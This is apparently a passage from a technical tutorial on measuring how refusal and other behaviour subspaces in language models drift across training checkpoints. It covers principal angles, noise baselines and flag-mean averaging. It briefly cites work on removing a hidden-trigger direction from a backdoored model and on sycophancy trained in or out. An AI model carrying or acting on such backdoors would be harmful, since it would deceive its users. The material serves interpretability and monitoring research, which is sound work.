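The overlap $S$ is the average squared length of the unit vectors in $A$ after projection onto $B$. Since $d_{\text{ch}}^2 = k(1-S)$, a reader who knows $k$ can compute either the overlap or the chordal distance from the other, so reporting both adds no information.

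A fourth score uses the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values:

$$D = 1 - \tfrac1k \|U^\top V\|_* = 1 - \tfrac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \cos\theta_i .$$

It is 0 for identical subspaces and 1 for perpendicular ones. Multiplying it by $2k$ gives the square of the Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two bases remain after rotating them within their subspaces to match as closely as possible.

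Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, list several more distances and explain that any distance between $k$-dimensional subspaces must be a function of the principal angles if rotating the whole space leaves it unchanged. Choosing a distance therefore means choosing how to combine the angles into one number. With some distances, a single angle can determine the result. The Martin distance, for example, depends on the product of the cosines, so it becomes infinite if one direction in a subspace is orthogonal to the other subspace, however well the remaining directions match.

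The same name can refer to different distances. Ye and Lim use "projection distance" for the sine of the largest principal angle, whereas *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the chordal distance defined above. When the principal angles are 20 and 70 degrees, the first distance is 0.94 and the second is 1.00.

### Why the full list matters

The plane in the earlier example had angles of 20 and 70 degrees. Compare it with a plane whose angles are both 45 degrees, and with one whose angles are 0 and 90:

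| Summary | 0° and 90° | 20° and 70° | 45° and 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chordal distance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Geodesic distance (radians) | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| Nuclear-norm drift score | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Largest angle | 90° | 70° | 45° |

Overlap and chordal distance are the same for two planes with principal angles of 20 and 70 degrees as for two planes with both angles at 45 degrees, because $\cos^2 20^\circ + \cos^2 70^\circ = 2\cos^2 45^\circ = 1$. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to reuse the old subspace. In the first case, one old direction keeps 88% of its squared length when projected onto the new subspace and another keeps 12%, while in the second case every old direction keeps half.

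The geodesic distance and the drift score separate these three cases, but each is a single number that other lists of angles could also produce. Reporting all $k$ angles takes almost no extra effort. The principal vectors are also worth saving because they identify the old directions that survived, which an experimenter can then ablate one at a time. When several angles are equal, as in the 45-degree case, the principal vectors aren't unique, although the angles still are, so no particular direction can be singled out as the one that survived.

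Two subspaces can overlap heavily and still differ in one direction that matters. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the five leading directions of two weight updates, one from clean fine-tuning and one from fine-tuning that planted a hidden trigger. Most of the angles were below 30 degrees, but one was above 70, and removing that one direction from the second update disabled the trigger. The overlap in such a case can be as high as 0.82, which would suggest that little had changed.

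Summary statistics sometimes let a reader recover part of a missing list of principal angles. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to repeat itself more, and compared subspaces built from neurons associated with repetition. They report an overlap of 0.96, a mean angle of 3.59 degrees and a chordal distance of 1.0. Since $d_{\text{ch}}^2 = k(1-S)$, $k$ must be 25. The angles then add up to about 90 degrees and their squared sines to 1, which is possible only if nearly all the change is in one or two directions. Probably 24 directions stayed the same and one was replaced, although the mean angle alone would suggest that the whole subspace turned slightly. Their method selects a small set of neurons before it estimates the subspace, so swapping one selected neuron for another between checkpoints could also produce these figures.

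### Subspaces of different dimensions

Two checkpoints may give subspaces of different dimensions, either because the dimension was set with an energy threshold or because a refusal direction split in two. If $A$ has $k$ dimensions and $B$ has $l > k$, then $U^\top V$ is $k \times l$ and has $k$ singular values, so there are $k$ principal angles.

Ye and Lim prove that the geodesic formula, applied to those $k$ angles, gives both the distance from $A$ to the nearest $k$-dimensional subspace inside $B$ and the distance from $B$ to the nearest $l$-dimensional subspace that contains $A$. The same holds for the chordal distance and the other distances on their list.

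This containment distance is zero whenever the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one, so it is not a metric. A metric is zero only between identical objects, and the direct distance between two objects is never greater than the total distance through a third. Suppose that refusal occupies a line at the first checkpoint, a plane containing that line at the second, and a perpendicular line in the same plane at the third. Each step has a containment distance of zero, so the distances between successive checkpoints add up to zero even though the first and last lines are 90 degrees apart.

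To get a true metric, Ye and Lim count every missing dimension as an angle of 90 degrees. The chordal version becomes

$$d = \Big(|k-l| + \sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,l)} \sin^2\theta_i\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For a line inside a three-dimensional subspace, the containment distance is 0 and this metric gives 1.41. The containment distance is better for testing whether an old direction has survived, while the metric is better for testing whether the whole subspace has changed, because it also increases when the subspace gains dimensions. A study can report both by giving the principal angles and the dimensions of the two subspaces.

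Wang, Yang and colleagues instead cut the larger basis down to the size of the smaller one before comparing them. This makes the result depend on the order of the directions. If the old refusal direction has become the second singular vector at the new checkpoint, cutting the new basis to its first vector gives an angle of 90 degrees, even though the full new subspace contains the old direction.

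Containment has the opposite weakness, because enlarging $B$ can only reduce the angles or leave them the same, and they are all zero once $B$ is the whole space. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) added 36 layers to a small trained transformer and calculated how strengthening each new layer would change the model's outputs, which gave 36 directions in output space. The smallest angle between their span and the span of 64 randomly sampled changes to the old weights was 79.6 degrees. With 1,024 sampled changes it fell to 59.2 degrees, although the new layers were the same. Comparisons of containment therefore need the same $l$ at each checkpoint, or a baseline that accounts for $l$.

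### Random subspaces are a weak baseline

An overlap of 0.3 sounds low until one knows what unrelated subspaces would give. If $A$ is fixed and $B$ is random, each entry of $U^\top V$ is the inner product of a fixed unit vector and a random one, and its square averages $1/d$. There are $k^2$ entries, and the overlap divides their total by $k$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{1}{k}\cdot k^2 \cdot \frac{1}{d} = \frac{k}{d}.$$

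For $k=5$ and $d=4{,}096$, the expected overlap is 0.0012. When the subspaces have different dimensions and the overlap is normalized by the smaller one, the expected value is the larger dimension divided by $d$.

Beating this baseline is only weak evidence that a direction has been preserved. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 between the old and new directions is more than six times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the angle between them is still 84 degrees, and 99% of the old direction's squared length comes from its component orthogonal to the new one. A probe or an ablation built on the old direction could fail completely even though the overlap is highly significant relative to chance.

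Random subspaces are also a poor model of unrelated features in a real network, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation occupied 100 dimensions, two unrelated five-dimensional subspaces within them would have an expected overlap of 0.05, about 40 times the figure for the full space. A fairer null comparison shuffles the harmful and harmless labels at one checkpoint, extracts a subspace from the shuffled data, and compares it with the subspace from the correctly labeled data. Shuffling preserves the uneven spread of the activations and removes only their connection to harm.

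The random baseline is most useful when the measured angles are large. Lok trained the enlarged transformer on books and then on code, and compared the 36-dimensional subspaces after each stage. The median angle was about 86 degrees. For random subspaces of the same 12.9-million-dimensional output space, all 36 angles were between 85 and 90 degrees, so the median was consistent with chance. But about five of the 36 measured angles were below 80 degrees and about one was below 60, so a few directions had partly carried over despite the near-random median.

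### Re-estimation at the same checkpoint

Two estimates of a subspace from separate sets of prompts can differ by a surprisingly large angle, even at a single checkpoint. The angle between checkpoints must exceed this one to support a claim of drift.

For a sense of scale, take the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3 8B and the 128 prompts per class that Arditi and colleagues used. Suppose that each activation scatters around its class average with an independent error of standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate, and that the true averages are $10s$ apart. Averaging 128 prompts reduces the error variance in each coordinate to $s^2/128$. Subtracting one average from the other doubles this to $s^2/64$. That is a small error in any one coordinate, but there are 4,096 coordinates, so the total error has a squared length of

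$$4096 \times \frac{s^2}{64} = 64 s^2 .$$

The true difference has a squared length of $100s^2$. Since the error is almost perpendicular to it, the estimated difference has a squared length of about $164s^2$. Two independent estimates have only the true part in common, so the cosine between them is about

$$\frac{100 s^2}{164 s^2} = 0.61,$$

which is an angle of 52 degrees. The cosine is 39 times as large as the typical cosine between random directions, and yet the model is exactly the same. A study that extracted the direction from new prompts at a later checkpoint, found an angle of 50 degrees, and called it drift would be reporting sampling error.

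In general, for $n$ prompts per class and a true difference of length $\Delta$,

$$\cos \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 2ds^2/n}.$$

Raising the expected cosine to 0.95 in this example would take about 1,560 prompts per class. The example makes the simplifying assumption that noise is equal in every coordinate. For real activations, one can replace $ds^2$ with the sum of the variances of all coordinates, but if a few directions dominate that sum, the cosine will vary more from one pair of samples to another.

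If the main estimate needs all 128 prompts per class, researchers can split them into halves and compare the two half-size estimates. This exaggerates the noise because each half has only 64 prompts per class, and the expected cosine in the example falls to 0.44. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychology corrects for this by converting a half-sample cosine $c$ into the full-sample value $2c/(1+c)$, which turns 0.44 back into 0.61.

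Resampling the same 128 prompts with replacement has the opposite bias. Two resamples share the original sample's error, and in the example their expected cosine is 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees. Using 44 degrees as the drift threshold for independent prompt sets would make false alarms likely, since estimates from an unchanged model would typically differ by 52 degrees.

### Why the same prompts should be used at both checkpoints

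Much of the sampling error comes from which prompts are chosen. If the harmful set happens to contain many chemistry questions, the estimated direction will lean towards chemistry. When both checkpoints are given the same prompts, most of this error shifts the two estimates in the same way and no longer adds to the angle between them. An unchanged model then gives an angle of exactly zero instead of 52 degrees.

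A shift is much easier to detect when both checkpoints use the same prompts. Suppose that training turns the true difference by 30 degrees and leaves the errors unchanged. With the same prompts, the expected cosine is $(86.6+64)/164 = 0.92$, or 23 degrees, against a baseline of 0 degrees. With new prompts at the later checkpoint, it is $86.6/164 = 0.53$, or 58 degrees, against a baseline of 52 degrees.

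The cost is that shared error can hide part of the rotation, which is why the measured angle is 23 degrees and not 30. To correct for this, one can divide the prompts into two separate sets, 1 and 2, and extract a direction from each at both checkpoints. Writing $A_1$ for the earlier checkpoint's direction from set 1, and so on, an estimate of the true cosine is

$$\frac{\cos(A_1, B_2)}{\sqrt{\cos(A_1, A_2)\,\cos(B_1, B_2)}}.$$

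With 128 prompts per class in each set, this gives $0.53/0.61 = 0.87$ in the example, which recovers the 30-degree angle. The correction becomes unstable when the cosines in the denominator are small, so it is not a substitute for using enough prompts.

Two estimates from the same prompts at the same checkpoint always agree, so repeating an estimate doesn't show how much the measured drift depends on the choice of prompts. To check this, researchers can resample the prompts, apply each resample to both checkpoints, and record the range of angles.

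Noise also accumulates along a path. Wang, Yang and colleagues add up the chordal distances between successive checkpoints and subtract the direct distance from start to finish. A positive remainder is meant to indicate a detour, but fresh sampling error at each checkpoint would also make the remainder positive. In the example above, ten steps between unchanged models would give a path length of 7.9, compared with a direct distance of 0.79.

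None of this captures variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds and comparing the results. In a case Lok describes, an earlier, coarser measure of the model's gradients appeared to show effective rank collapsing during continued training. The drop did not replicate across several seeds, and Lok traced it to projecting the gradients into a low-dimensional space and to a single early checkpoint.

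### What the Davis–Kahan theorem bounds

Subspaces from PCA, from the SVD of paired differences or from an RFM consist of eigenvectors, and eigenvectors can be unstable in their own way. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far they can turn when the underlying matrix changes. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a form that is easy to apply here. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix at the reference checkpoint, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and let $\Sigma + E$ be the matrix after a change $E$. If $A$ and $B$ are the spans of their $k$ leading eigenvectors, then

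$$d_{\text{ch}}(A,B) \;\le\; \frac{2\min\!\big(\sqrt{k}\,\|E\|_{\text{op}},\; \|E\|_F\big)}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}},$$

where $\|E\|_{\text{op}}$ is the most by which $E$ can stretch a unit vector. The denominator is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. For the paired differences $H$, the relevant matrix is $H^\top H$, whose eigenvectors are the singular vectors of $H$, and Yu and colleagues also give a bound directly in terms of singular values.

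The gap can matter more than the size of the change. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 9 and 1, and $\|E\|_{\text{op}} = 0.5$. For $k=1$ the gap is 1 and the bound on the sine is $2 \times 0.5/1 = 1$, so the leading direction might have turned by 90 degrees. For $k=2$ the gap is 8, so the chordal distance is at most 0.18 and neither angle can exceed about 10 degrees. The plane spanned by the two leading directions has barely moved, although the directions may have rotated freely within it.

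$k$ should therefore be chosen where the gap between consecutive eigenvalues is large. A rule that keeps 90% of the energy may cut between two nearly equal eigenvalues, and then a trivial change in the model or a few different prompts can replace one of the directions. When the gap is small, a large angle is weak evidence that training reorganised anything.

The classical version of the theorem uses a gap that mixes eigenvalues from both matrices. The variant uses eigenvalues from only one, so researchers can check the gap at the reference checkpoint before making any comparisons. The result is an upper bound, and in Yu and colleagues' two-dimensional example it is twice the true sine. The matrix $E$ also contains both sampling error and real change, which the theorem can't separate. If an estimate of the sampling error alone gives a bound of 0.18 and the measured distance is 0.6, something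 besides sampling must have moved the subspace. If the bound is 1, researchers need re-estimation to tell whether sampling error explains the distance.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a difference-in-means direction, because computing one doesn't involve choosing between eigenvectors. In the noise example, the corresponding ratio is the length of the error, $8s$, to the length of the true difference, $10s$.

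### What the angles leave out

Even an exact list of angles describes only part of how a model uses a subspace. Wang, Yang and colleagues set out the rest with a simple local model of behaviour,

$$P(\text{behaviour}) \approx \operatorname{logistic}\big(\beta^\top U^\top x + \tau\big),$$

where the logistic function converts any number into a probability. The coordinates $U^\top x$ show where an activation lies in the subspace, $\beta$ is how strongly each coordinate affects the behaviour, and $\tau$ sets the threshold. Principal angles compare only the span of $U$ at one checkpoint with its span at another. Behaviour can change through any of the other terms while every angle stays at zero.

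Two such changes appeared in the toy model. One was weaker activation, which the QR step hides by rescaling every vector to length one. The other was a constant shift, which cancels before the angles are computed.

Grassmannian distances also ignore sign, since $r$ and $-r$ span the same line. A difference-in-means direction points from harmless to harmful, so its sign matters. If the direction reversed, a frozen probe would rank prompts in exactly the wrong order, so it is better to report the signed cosine when $k=1$. Singular vectors have arbitrary signs, so losing the sign doesn't matter for them.

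The angles also don't reflect the singular vectors' order of importance. If the first and fifth singular vectors trade places, the five-dimensional subspace stays the same, though the component that accounted for most of the variation may now account for little. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the first $k$ vectors for each $k = 1, 2, \dots, 5$ detects the swap, and these nested subspaces form what is called a flag.

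*Rewriting or Reweighting?* shows that principal angles can be a poor guide to how useful a subspace remains. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured overlap and also tested how well the original subspace still separated examples of a behaviour from counterexamples at the new checkpoint, as a fraction of the separation in the new subspace. Two models trained with SFT and then DPO, one to increase repetition and one to reduce it, had almost the same overlap with the original subspace (0.598 and 0.604), but the original subspace kept 90% of the separation in one model and 70% in the other.

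The same study's main result needs similar care. Across repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with a user regardless of the truth), the average overlap with the original subspace was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. The researchers conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, whereas DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing geometry. But for sycophancy, DPO also changed the behaviour much less. Between the first and last saved checkpoints, the probability of the sycophantic answer rose from 0.355 to 0.370 in the DPO run meant to increase it and fell to 0.342 in the one meant to reduce it. The two SFT runs ended far apart, at 0.886 and 0.442. DPO's smaller rotation may therefore reflect a smaller change in the model rather than a different kind of change. Comparing runs with equal changes in behaviour would help separate these explanations.

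Principal angles don't measure a subspace's causal role, since a subspace can stay fixed while later layers stop using it. Testing causal role requires ablating and adding the old and new principal vectors at both checkpoints.

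## Averaging subspaces with flag manifolds

Principal angles compare two subspaces at a time, so ten checkpoints require 45 comparisons, and every extra seed or prompt set adds more. An average subspace gives the whole group a single reference and a measure of how close the subspaces are to it. The main tool for computing this average is the flag mean, which was developed in work on collections of images.

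As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a flag average of safety subspaces. Wang, Yang and colleagues, for instance, compare their subspaces in pairs. The uses suggested below are therefore proposals. The evidence for the method comes from faces, handwritten digits, video clips and synthetic data.

### Why averaging the basis vectors fails

Averaging basis vectors can lose a dimension even when the subspaces are identical. For example, $(e_1, e_2)$ and $(e_2, e_1)$ are bases for the same plane, but averaging them vector by vector gives $(e_1+e_2)/2$ twice, which spans only a line. When the basis vectors are singular vectors, their signs are also arbitrary, so an average can even be zero, as it is for $v$ and $-v$.

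Rotating every basis to match one checkpoint's basis before averaging would avoid this, but the answer would then depend on which checkpoint supplied the basis. Projectors are a better starting point, because $UU^\top$ is the same matrix for every orthonormal basis $U$ of a subspace. For $N$ subspaces, the average projector is

$$\bar P = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N U_i U_i^\top .$$

This matrix is usually not a projector itself, so one more step has to turn it into a subspace.

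The flag mean is unnecessary for single difference-in-means directions. Their signs are already consistent, so summing the unit vectors works well enough. The flag mean is useful when $k > 1$ or when the signs are arbitrary.

### The flag mean

Draper, Kirby and colleagues (2014), in *A flag representation for finite collections of subspaces of mixed dimensions*, introduced the following procedure:

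1. Compute an orthonormal basis $U_i$ for each subspace. The subspaces can have different dimensions.
2. Place the bases side by side in one wide matrix $X$.
3. Take the singular value decomposition $X = W \Sigma V^\top$.
4. Keep the first $q$ columns of $W$. Their span is the $q$-dimensional flag mean.

These columns are also the leading eigenvectors of the average projector. Multiplying $X$ by its transpose gives

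$$XX^\top = \sum_{i=1}^N U_iU_i^\top = N\bar P, \qquad XX^\top = W\Sigma^2W^\top,$$

so column $w_j$ is an eigenvector of $\bar P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_j = \sigma_j^2/N$. Among all $q$-dimensional subspaces, the span of the first $q$ eigenvectors captures the most of $\bar P$, and for subspaces of equal dimension this makes the sum of squared chordal distances to the group as small as possible.

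The eigenvalues have a direct meaning:

$$\lambda_j = w_j^\top \bar P w_j = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \|U_i^\top w_j\|^2 .$$

Each term is the squared cosine of the angle between $w_j$ and one of the subspaces. An eigenvalue of 1 means every subspace contains $w_j$, and an eigenvalue of 0 means $w_j$ is perpendicular to all of them. Values in between are ambiguous. An eigenvalue of 0.5 could mean that half the subspaces contain $w_j$ and the rest are perpendicular to it, or that $w_j$ is at 45 degrees to all of them. Listing the $N$ squared cosines separately distinguishes these cases.

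The computation is small. The bases of ten five-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional activation space form a matrix with 50 columns, and there is no need to build $\bar P$, which would have 16.8 million entries.

Suppose two planes meet along $e_1$ at an angle of 60 degrees. The first column of $W$ is $e_1$, with eigenvalue 1. The second lies halfway between the planes, 30 degrees from each, with eigenvalue 0.75. The one-dimensional average is therefore the shared line, and the two-dimensional average is a plane that contains it. A nested sequence of subspaces like this is called a flag, hence the method's name.

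The flag doesn't determine how many directions to keep. In *An Order Fitting Rule for Optimal Subspace Averaging*, Santamaria, Scharf and colleagues choose the dimension $q$ that brings the average subspace's projector closest, in mean squared error, to the projectors of the group. Leaving out a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ adds $\lambda_j$ to this error and including it adds $1-\lambda_j$, so the rule keeps exactly those directions with eigenvalues above one half. It can also return $q=0$, which means the group has no common subspace. When they simulated 200 noisy copies of one subspace, the estimated dimension jumped from zero to the correct value as the noise fell.

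### Three checkpoints and an outlier

Suppose that three checkpoints have refusal directions in one plane, at 0, 10 and 80 degrees. Their average projector is

$$\bar P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.667 & 0.114 \\ 0.114 & 0.333 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of 0.70 and 0.30. The leading eigenvector, and so the flag mean, lies at 17.2 degrees. By the one-half rule, the group has one common direction.

An older average, the Karcher mean, minimises the sum of squared geodesic distances instead. Here it is the average of the angles, 30 degrees. The third checkpoint pulls it much further than the flag mean because the squared angle keeps growing quickly at large distances, while the squared sine levels off. *Finding the Subspace Mean or Median to Fit Your Need* (Marrinan, Beveridge and colleagues, 2014) also found that the flag mean was less affected by outliers than the Karcher mean on real and synthetic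 data. The flag mean was also orders of magnitude faster to compute, since the Karcher mean needs an iterative search.

Even so, the flag mean, at 17 degrees, is outside the range of the two checkpoints that agree. *The Flag Median and FlagIRLS* (Mankovich, King and colleagues, 2022) proposes the flag median, which minimises the sum of chordal distances without squaring them. This sum is 1.31 at the flag mean and reaches its minimum of 1.11 at 10 degrees, so the flag median coincides with the second checkpoint.

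For lines in a plane, one of the data lines is always a median. As a candidate line rotates from one data line to the next, its distance to each data line follows part of an arch of a sine curve, so the sum of the distances is lowest at one of those two lines. In more dimensions, the median can fall between the data.

### Computing the flag median

No single decomposition gives the median, so Mankovich and colleagues reach it through a series of weighted flag means. FlagIRLS, short for iteratively reweighted least squares, works as follows:

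1. Start from a guess $Y$.
2. Measure the chordal distance $d_i$ from $Y$ to each subspace, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero.
3. Multiply each basis $U_i$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i}$, stack the results and take the leading left singular vectors as the new $Y$.
4. Repeat until the sum of distances stops falling.

Each basis appears twice in $XX^\top$, so its projector gets weight $1/d_i$. A subspace at distance 0.1 therefore counts ten times as much as one at distance 1.

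When FlagIRLS starts from the flag mean, at 17.2 degrees, the weights of the three checkpoints are 3.4, 8.0 and 1.1. The first step moves the estimate to 8.8 degrees, and later steps approach 10. When it starts from 70 degrees, it settles at 80, a local minimum where the sum of distances is 1.92, much higher than at the best answer. Mankovich and colleagues have no proof that FlagIRLS converges, and they run it from several starting points as a check. For checkpoints, the flag mean is a sensible starting point, and each checkpoint's own subspace is an alternative.

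Their main test of robustness used 200 three-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space, 180 clustered around a known centre and 20 drawn at random. The flag median was at a chordal distance of 0.0017 from the centre, and the flag mean at 0.0128. The median's error was more than seven times smaller, but both errors were under one degree. The clustered subspaces were also only about a degree from the centre, whereas two estimates of a refusal direction from one checkpoint can differ by 50 degrees. It isn't clear whether the median would keep its advantage with that much noise.

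A test on handwritten digits is a little closer to real use. Mankovich and colleagues treated each image as a line in 784-dimensional space, averaged 20 images of the digit 1 with a growing number of 9s, and gave the averages to a neural network that recognises digits. The network misread the flag mean once the set contained nine 9s, but still recognised the median as a 1 with eleven, so the median's advantage was not large.

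### When the data are themselves flags

Principal angles ignore the order in which an SVD ranks its directions. Keeping that order means treating each checkpoint as a flag

$$V_1 \subset V_2 \subset \dots \subset V_m .$$

The list of dimensions is the flag's signature. A signature of (1, 3), for example, describes a line inside a three-dimensional subspace. All flags with the same signature form a flag manifold, and when the signature has only one entry, this manifold is the Grassmannian.

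Two flags can differ even when their largest subspaces are identical, as *Online Subspace Learning on Flag Manifolds for System Identification* (2025) points out. Consider the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$, with $e_1$ as the leading direction at one checkpoint and $e_2$ at the next. Mankovich and Birdal (2023), in *Chordal Averaging on Flag Manifolds and Its Applications*, use a distance that registers this swap:

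$$d = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(m_j - \|X_j^\top Y_j\|_F^2\big)\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $X_j$ and $Y_j$ contain the $m_j$ directions that level $j$ adds to each flag. In this example both levels have turned by 90 degrees, and the distance is 1.41.

The chordal flag-mean is the flag with the smallest sum of squared distances to the given flags. Suppose three seeds give the same plane, with $e_1$ leading in two of them and $e_2$ in the third. The ordinary flag mean of the planes has both eigenvalues equal to 1, so it doesn't determine the order of $e_1$ and $e_2$, whereas the chordal flag-mean puts $e_1$ first. The chordal flag-mean is harder to compute because each level has its own average projector and the levels must stay perpendicular, so Mankovich and Birdal search over sets of perpendicular unit vectors. They use the same reweighting to compute a median for flags, and prove that, away from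 the data points, the algorithm's steps never increase the sum of distances.

That proof doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose there are only two seeds, with first levels spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$. Every line in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$ is then an equally good first level for the average. Uniqueness is easy to check for the ordinary flag mean, whose $q$-dimensional answer is unique whenever $\lambda_q > \lambda_{q+1}$. Mankovich and Birdal offer no comparable test for flags and describe the uniqueness of chordal averages as largely unstudied. Anyone using the chordal flag-mean on checkpoints should therefore repeat the search from different starting points and see whether the answers agree.

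One of their experiments resembles averaging over prompt sets. They computed three principal components from 198 pictures of cats and dogs, then split the pictures into up to six groups, computed the components for each group, and averaged them. The chordal flag-mean came closer to the full-data components than the ordinary flag mean did. But they measured closeness with the flag distance, which depends on the order of the components, and the ordinary flag mean doesn't use that order. The result shows that the order carries usable information, but not whether the chordal flag-mean gave a better subspace.

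### Estimating several dimensions together

All the flags in an average need the same signature, and some extraction methods don't produce flags. Of the methods that Wang, Miehling and colleagues compare, PCA and SVD give nested subspaces automatically, because the leading three components include the leading two. K-means doesn't, since going from two clusters to three can move every centre. The refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues are trained separately for each dimension, so they need not nest either. Without nesting, an apparent change between $k=2$ at one checkpoint and $k=3$ at the next could come from the extraction method rather than the model.

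Szwagier and Pennec (2025), in *Nested subspace learning with flags*, estimate all the dimensions in one optimisation. Many methods look for the subspace whose projector $\Pi$ minimises some function $f(\Pi)$. Their "flag trick" chooses a list of candidate dimensions, such as 1, 2 and 5, and minimises

$$f\Big(\tfrac13(\Pi_1 + \Pi_2 + \Pi_5)\Big)$$

over nested subspaces. The first direction belongs to all three subspaces, so it has a weight of 1 in this average. The second has a weight of 2/3, and the other three have 1/3 each. The search therefore puts what matters most into the smallest subspace. Applied to PCA, the trick returns the ordinary principal components, and the solution is unique when the eigenvalues on either side of each cut differ.

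In one test, Szwagier and Pennec mixed 90 images of handwritten zeros with 10 images of other digits and measured how far each image lay from the fitted subspace. A single five-dimensional subspace didn't separate the zeros from the other digits, while the flag with dimensions 1, 2 and 5 separated them clearly. This is one small dataset, but it shows that a subspace with a single fixed $k$ can fit the outliers too if $k$ is too large.

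Winninger wanted an extraction method that would find the dimension of the refusal subspace automatically. The flag trick doesn't quite do that, because someone still has to list the candidate dimensions, but it lets researchers choose among them after fitting. They could fit one flag per checkpoint, ablate its levels in turn, and see at which dimension refusal disappears. If a checkpoint needed five dimensions where an earlier one needed two, that would be evidence that the model had changed, and the two fits would still be comparable.

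### A stable reference

The accuracy of an anchored comparison depends on the accuracy of its anchor. In the earlier noise example, with 128 prompts per class, a single difference-in-means estimate lies about 39 degrees from the true direction. The flag mean of ten such estimates, each from a separate prompt set, would lie about 14 degrees from it.

Pooling all 1,280 prompts per class and extracting one direction gives the same 14 degrees with less work. Averaging is useful when pooling isn't possible. For example, ten fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint with different seeds produce ten models, each with its own activations, and the average of their subspaces describes what the fine-tuning recipe tends to produce. Averaging also helps when one prompt set may be faulty, such as when it covers only a single topic. The flag median is the safer choice then, and the prompt set whose subspace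 is farthest from the median is the one to inspect.

The one-half rule is unsuitable here. With 64 prompts per class, the leading eigenvalue of ten estimates is about 0.49, so under this rule they would have no common subspace, even though all ten come from the same model and their flag mean is only about 20 degrees from the true subspace. The rule requires a subspace close to the individual estimates, but when those are noisy, a good average can be far from all of them.

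Before averaging subspace estimates, it makes sense to check that they agree. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) measures the principal angles between repeated estimates of language and vision subspaces, using a random subspace of the same dimension as a baseline, and also reports the cosines between matching basis vectors. If the angles are small and the cosines are low, the subspace is stable and only its basis is changing, so an ordinary flag mean is appropriate but a flag with a fixed order is not.

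### A core that every checkpoint shares

The flag mean of the subspaces from all checkpoints in one training run orders directions from most to least widely shared. Directions with eigenvalues near 1 would span a subspace that later training left in place, and a monitor built on that subspace might need fewer refits.

An eigenvalue must be very close to 1 to show that a direction is shared by every checkpoint. If a direction has eigenvalue $\lambda$ across $N$ checkpoints, its squared cosine with the farthest checkpoint's subspace can be as low as $1 - N(1-\lambda)$. With ten checkpoints, an eigenvalue of 0.95 allows one subspace to be 45 degrees from the direction, and 0.90 allows one to be orthogonal to it. If that is the final checkpoint, a direction counted as part of the core is missing from the model that people will use. The smallest squared cosine is therefore worth reporting next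 to the eigenvalue.

The "core" also depends on which checkpoints are averaged. If a developer saved one checkpoint before preference training and nine during it, the core mostly describes preference training. Weighting the projectors so that each stage counts equally corrects this. Calling the core a shared mechanism also requires ablation tests at each checkpoint.

### Eigenvalues as a sign of fragmentation

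If a group of subspaces splits into several groups, more than one eigenvalue becomes large. Santamaria and colleagues also summarise the disagreement in one number, $\sum_j \lambda_j(1-\lambda_j)$, which is zero when all the subspaces are identical. For subspaces of equal dimension, it is the average squared chordal distance over all pairs, including each subspace paired with itself. The table gives the eigenvalues and this number for ten checkpoints with one direction each.

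| Ten directions | Eigenvalues | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0 |
| Steady rotation from 0° to 81° | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Six along one axis, four along a perpendicular one | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Unchanged model, new prompts each time | 0.65, then nine of 0.04 | 0.57 |
| All perpendicular | ten of 0.10 | 0.90 |

The spread alone is an unreliable sign of drift, because sampling noise in an unchanged model, again with 128 prompts per class, produces a larger spread than a real division into two groups. The full list of eigenvalues separates these cases better, since noise gives one large value and a long flat tail, while two groups give two large values.

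Detecting a split within one checkpoint requires a different average. In the toy model, averaging the fraud and weapons directions at each checkpoint would reveal the split that the pooled difference-in-means missed, because the eigenvalues change from 1 and 0 before training to 0.5 and 0.5 after it.

Real categories will probably be less tidy. If each pair of Joad and colleagues' 11 refusal directions had a cosine of 0.5, the middle of the typical range they found, the leading eigenvalue would be 0.55 and the other ten would be 0.05 each. If the leading eigenvalue fell over training, that would suggest the categories were separating, as long as the prompts, and so the sampling noise, stayed the same.

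### What averaging loses

The average projector is a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the checkpoints. In the table's steady rotation, the ten checkpoints are at 0, 9, 18 and so on up to 81 degrees. If a second model visited the same directions in the order 0, 81, 9, 72, 18, 63, 27, 54, 36, 45, the flag mean would still be at 40.5 degrees and the eigenvalues would be the same. But the second model would have turned through 405 degrees in total, compared with 81 for the first. Someone who saw the first history could reasonably predict that the next checkpoint would be at around 90 degrees, while the second history shows no such trend.

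A steady rotation and an abrupt change can also produce nearly the same eigenvalues. If eight checkpoints shared one direction and two had switched to a perpendicular one, the eigenvalues would be 0.80 and 0.20, almost the same as for the rotation. The distinction matters because a developer would look for the training step that caused an abrupt change, while a steady rotation has no such step.

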